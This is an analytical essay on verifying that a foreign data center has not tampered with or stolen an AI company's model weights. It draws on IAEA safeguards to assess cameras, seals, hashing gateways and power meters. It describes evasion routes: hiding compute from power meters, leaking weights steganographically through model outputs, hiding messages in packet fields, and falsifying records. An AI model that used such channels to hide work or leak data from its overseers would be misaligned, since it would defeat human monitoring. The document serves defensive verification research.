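The IAEA often shares instruments with the nuclear plants it inspects. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) gives the agency's reasons. Sharing can produce data that the agency couldn't get with strictly independent equipment. It also divides the cost, disturbs the plant less and reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation.

The arguments against sharing instruments with the operator apply equally to a data center. Outsiders may doubt the agency's independence, and the agency may struggle to show that the data is authentic. An operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs, or sees its data, can more easily find a way around it. The extra protection that sharing requires may also cost more than sharing saves.

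The agency therefore keeps the shared instrument under seal, and the operator may open it only with an inspector present. The agency also approves and installs every software update. Before approving an arrangement, it commissions a study of how someone could defeat the equipment. The study assumes an adversary with a state's resources. This adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, can practice on a copy, and can make an exact counterfeit of a damaged enclosure. The California company should assume the same adversary.

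The company could easily adopt two of the agency's practices. The agency may use readings from an operator's untrusted equipment, but only to check whether they are consistent with other evidence, and the company could treat the host's badge log the same way. The agency also withholds shared measurements until the operator has made its own declaration, so that the operator can't fit the declaration to them. The company should likewise obtain the maintenance ticket before revealing what its own instruments recorded.

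### When each side distrusts the device

The company fears that the host will tamper with the instruments, while the host fears that they will be used for spying. A camera could film another tenant's racks, and a network device could copy secrets or carry an attack. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that both sides agree on one simple, published design, examine it together and supervise its manufacture. The host can then scan the delivered devices and take some apart.

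The host should choose at random which sensors to dismantle. Suppose the company delivers 60 door sensors and the host dismantles 10. If the company had doctored six, the host would have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one. If it had doctored only one, the chance would be 17 percent. Random dismantling deters large-scale cheating well but could easily miss a single spying device. The company can likewise remove installed sensors at random and examine them at home for signs of tampering by the host.

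Between visits, the company depends on tamper-evident enclosures. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) explains that a seal on a cabinet door shows whether someone opened the door but not whether they drilled through the side. A tamper-evident enclosure also shows damage to the walls. It might have optical fibers in them that stop transmitting light when cut, or a surface coating that is hard to repair invisibly.

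To guard against spying, the host can restrict each device to agreed outputs, such as one short message a minute. The host also wants to read these messages, but the company wants them encrypted so that the host can't tell when a sensor has detected something or failed. As a compromise, the device could encrypt its messages and the company could disclose the old keys a month later. The host could keep copies of the messages and then check that they contained only what the contract allowed. By then, a spying device might have sent a month of secrets, so the host would still want the messages to be small.

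### Cameras, door sensors and sealed racks

Inspections and verifier-owned cameras need the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that international inspectors could start visiting data centers and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. A camera like the IAEA's, which signs pictures inside a sealed housing, could point at the company's racks and leave other tenants out of view.

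Baker and colleagues class cameras as a supplement because footage can't verify what a cluster is computing. That limitation matters less when the question is who opened a server.

Motion sensors can show that someone entered an aisle when they weren't supposed to. Smartt and Gastelum describe microwave beams that a person interrupts and infrared sensors that respond to body heat. Both return to normal once the person leaves, so each sensor needs its own signed log.

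A sealed rack gives more direct evidence of access to the machines. If the host owns the rack, the company may not be allowed to coat or alter it. An inspector could instead record the metal's electrical signature with an eddy current reader and check it later for changes caused by cutting, drilling or welding. But the back and underside of a rack may be hard to reach, and ordinary work can leave scratches that look like tampering.

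*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a project to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI chips in working data centers. It estimates 2 to 10 person-years of work and deployment within one to three years. A more ambitious proposal, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), puts the AI chip and a second processor in an enclosure. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it would erase their secret keys and, optionally, disable the AI chip permanently.

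Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's equipment does, rather than absolute protection. That seems right for a treaty, where detection can lead to sanctions. It is less satisfactory for a weight owner, because detecting a theft afterwards doesn't recover the weights. An enclosure that erased the keys when tampered with would help more, since it would leave the thief nothing to steal. But if it also disabled the chips, one careless repair could destroy an eight-GPU server worth about $240,000, at the $30,000 per GPU that Baker and colleagues cite.

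Repairs are the main practical problem with sealed racks. Meta recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day, while training a model on 16,384 GPUs, roughly the size of the Abu Dhabi cluster. If every interruption required someone to open a sealed rack, the company would need an inspector based nearby.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues estimate that links between servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a 1-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. A tap therefore has to keep samples or hashes. Tapping the faster links between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the server.

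*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) avoids those links by placing a gateway where the cluster connects to the outside world. The gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the host stores the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the host must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

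Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides the light in a fiber, gives the host a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the host can confirm that only correct hashes are leaving.

The gateway also has to prevent hidden messages in the technical fields of each data packet. Some of these fields must contain random numbers, and if either side chose the numbers, it could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the host commits to 0110 and the company to 1011, the result is 1101, which neither side could have controlled. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries little information.

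The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. Small numerical variations between runs leave some freedom in the choice of words, which a thief could use to encode about 0.1 bits per token, the unit of text a model produces. For 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the 16,000 GPUs in Abu Dhabi could leak a 2-terabyte model in about 58 days. These are worst cases in which the thief controls every answer. Making the computation exactly repeatable would close most of the leak.

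The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at 39 megabits per second, while a typical data center link runs at 100 gigabits per second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They also assume that no data can leave except through the gateway. This requires physical monitoring of the building, because the gateway would not record someone opening a machine's case or carrying out a disk.

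### Power meters

Power meters, which outside verifiers have hoped would show how much computing a cluster does, can miss hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested the idea on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use what it saves for hidden work.

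Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. With the team's measurements, the hidden work that a meter can't rule out, as a share of the same capacity, is roughly the smaller of

2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

The first expression is the energy limit on hidden work. It rises with the amount of declared work, and uncertainty about the chip's idle power raises it slightly. The second is the time limit, since hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. It includes a factor of 2 because hidden work can use a number format that runs twice as fast. The two limits are equal at *h* = 0.42, where the hidden work could reach 1.16 times what the machine can do in its declared format.

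That worst case may not be achievable. In an actual test, the team hid 41% of a machine's capacity while keeping the total energy reading the same as in an honest run.

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that the team measured | 0.071 |
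| The chip was warm throughout | 0.059 |

Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it. The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish from outside. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the figure stays near 1. All four rows assume that nobody can falsify the meter and that the declared work actually ran. The experiments used the chip's own energy counter, not an external meter, and Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the bound to a whole facility.

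A meter can do better at recognizing the kind of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current with a coil that measures it from outside. A detector that had learned only the permitted work (running AI models and idling) flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. But the verifier needs recordings of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left out the idle recordings, the detector flagged 99.97 percent of permitted idling.

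Other laboratories are collecting the data these methods need. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 and refers to a public collection of 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings.

For the outage in Abu Dhabi, the company needs to know only whether the server was on. Suppose each server draws 10 kilowatts. A meter on the server's own supply would show the load falling to zero at 2:10. A meter on a rack of four would show a drop from 40 to 30 kilowatts, which is still obvious. On the supply to all 2,000 servers, the change would be 0.05 percent and would be lost in ordinary fluctuations. The company therefore needs meters at the server or rack. An operator could plug in a heater to replace the missing load, but would have to switch over without a visible jump and imitate the server's usual variation.

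| Instrument | What it would record at 2:10 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's camera | A person at the rack | In use at nuclear plants |
| Seal on the rack or case | That someone opened it | In use at nuclear plants |
| Enclosure that erases keys | Tampering with the chips | Proposal |
| Gateway that hashes traffic | Nothing about the case | Design and software simulation |
| Power meter | The server switching off | Available, though estimating computation is still experimental |

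### Cross-checking the night's records

Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification, each able to work if another fails. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They expect that states could evade the technical layers until research improves them, while whistleblower programs and interviews could begin with little preparation. The layers were designed for international agreements on large-scale computing, but using several checks that don't depend on one another can also help with a single server.

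If a technician opened the case at 2:10 with the power off, five records should show it. The company can compare those records with two innocent explanations.

| Record | Loose network cable | Automatic shutdown, restarted by hand | Case opened with the power off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge log | Technician enters at 2:04 | Technician enters at 2:04 | Technician enters at 2:04 |
| Footage | Server stays closed | Server stays closed | Lid comes off |
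| Power meter | Lower, but not zero | Zero | Zero |
| Server log | No restart | Restart at 2:50 | Restart at 2:50 |
| Attestation | Same virtual machine key | New key | New key |

To make an opened case look like a loose network cable, the operator would have to falsify four records consistently, leaving only the badge log unchanged. If it blamed an automatic shutdown instead, it would have to falsify only the footage, and perhaps add an error message to the server log, because opening the case and an automatic shutdown otherwise leave the same records. An operator that plans ahead will choose the explanation that requires falsifying the fewest records.

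The company should therefore look for instruments that can distinguish the most likely cover story from what really happened. A second power meter would not help with this, but a seal on the server case would, because the operator would have to falsify both the footage and the seal.

The number of records matters less than the number of parties who control them. If the operator owns the cameras, meters and logs and has stolen a signing key, one party controls all the records. If the company owns the camera and an independent inspector controls the seal, the operator has to defeat or corrupt two other parties. If it has a 10 percent chance of succeeding against each, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating both is 1 percent. A shared power failure or a bribed contractor who services both the camera and the seal would raise that chance.

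### Cost, access and bribery

Independent instruments can be expensive, especially in a finished building. At one nuclear facility that Tolk and colleagues describe, the designers had left long sensor cables unprotected, and workers later had to fit several hundred meters of tamper-indicating conduit with sealed junction boxes. Inspectors then had to check all of it, which can mean putting up scaffolding. Signing the data beside the sensor avoids most of this work. The company can also limit the expense by monitoring only its own racks and the routes to them.

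The problem is harder for governments because they have many sites to check. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider on-site inspections effective but too costly for the US export control office to use routinely. They suggest checking chip locations remotely first, then following up with video and then visits where something looks wrong. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but the United States has no accreditation system for them yet.

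The host has reasonable objections to letting outsiders in. Its staff must escort each visitor, and a failed instrument may stay broken until someone from the verifier arrives. Tolk and colleagues suggest maintaining the equipment remotely and using sensors that automatically report tampering, so that inspectors can visit less often. When partners ask the IAEA, "Why don't you trust us?", Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust these partners want would often let them alter the equipment or its data.

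Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This helps a company whose host cooperates, but a host that refuses access can't yet offer a technical replacement of equal value. A host can also withdraw access later, as Iran did when it had the agency's cameras removed. The contract should therefore allow the company to stop sending weights if its instruments have to be removed.

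Bribery is harder to rule out. The Supermicro case allegedly involved a "friendly" auditor. Avellar and Grunewald add that a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against a list submitted in advance.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that bribery could defeat the measures that protect a host's secrets, but reply that hosts already run this risk with their own staff. That is a fair answer to the host, but it doesn't reassure the company, which needs its inspector to report honestly on the host. The company could send two inspectors from different employers, chosen at random shortly before each visit. If both were bribed, they could still certify a broken seal as intact, but they couldn't change a power reading that had reached California at 2:10.
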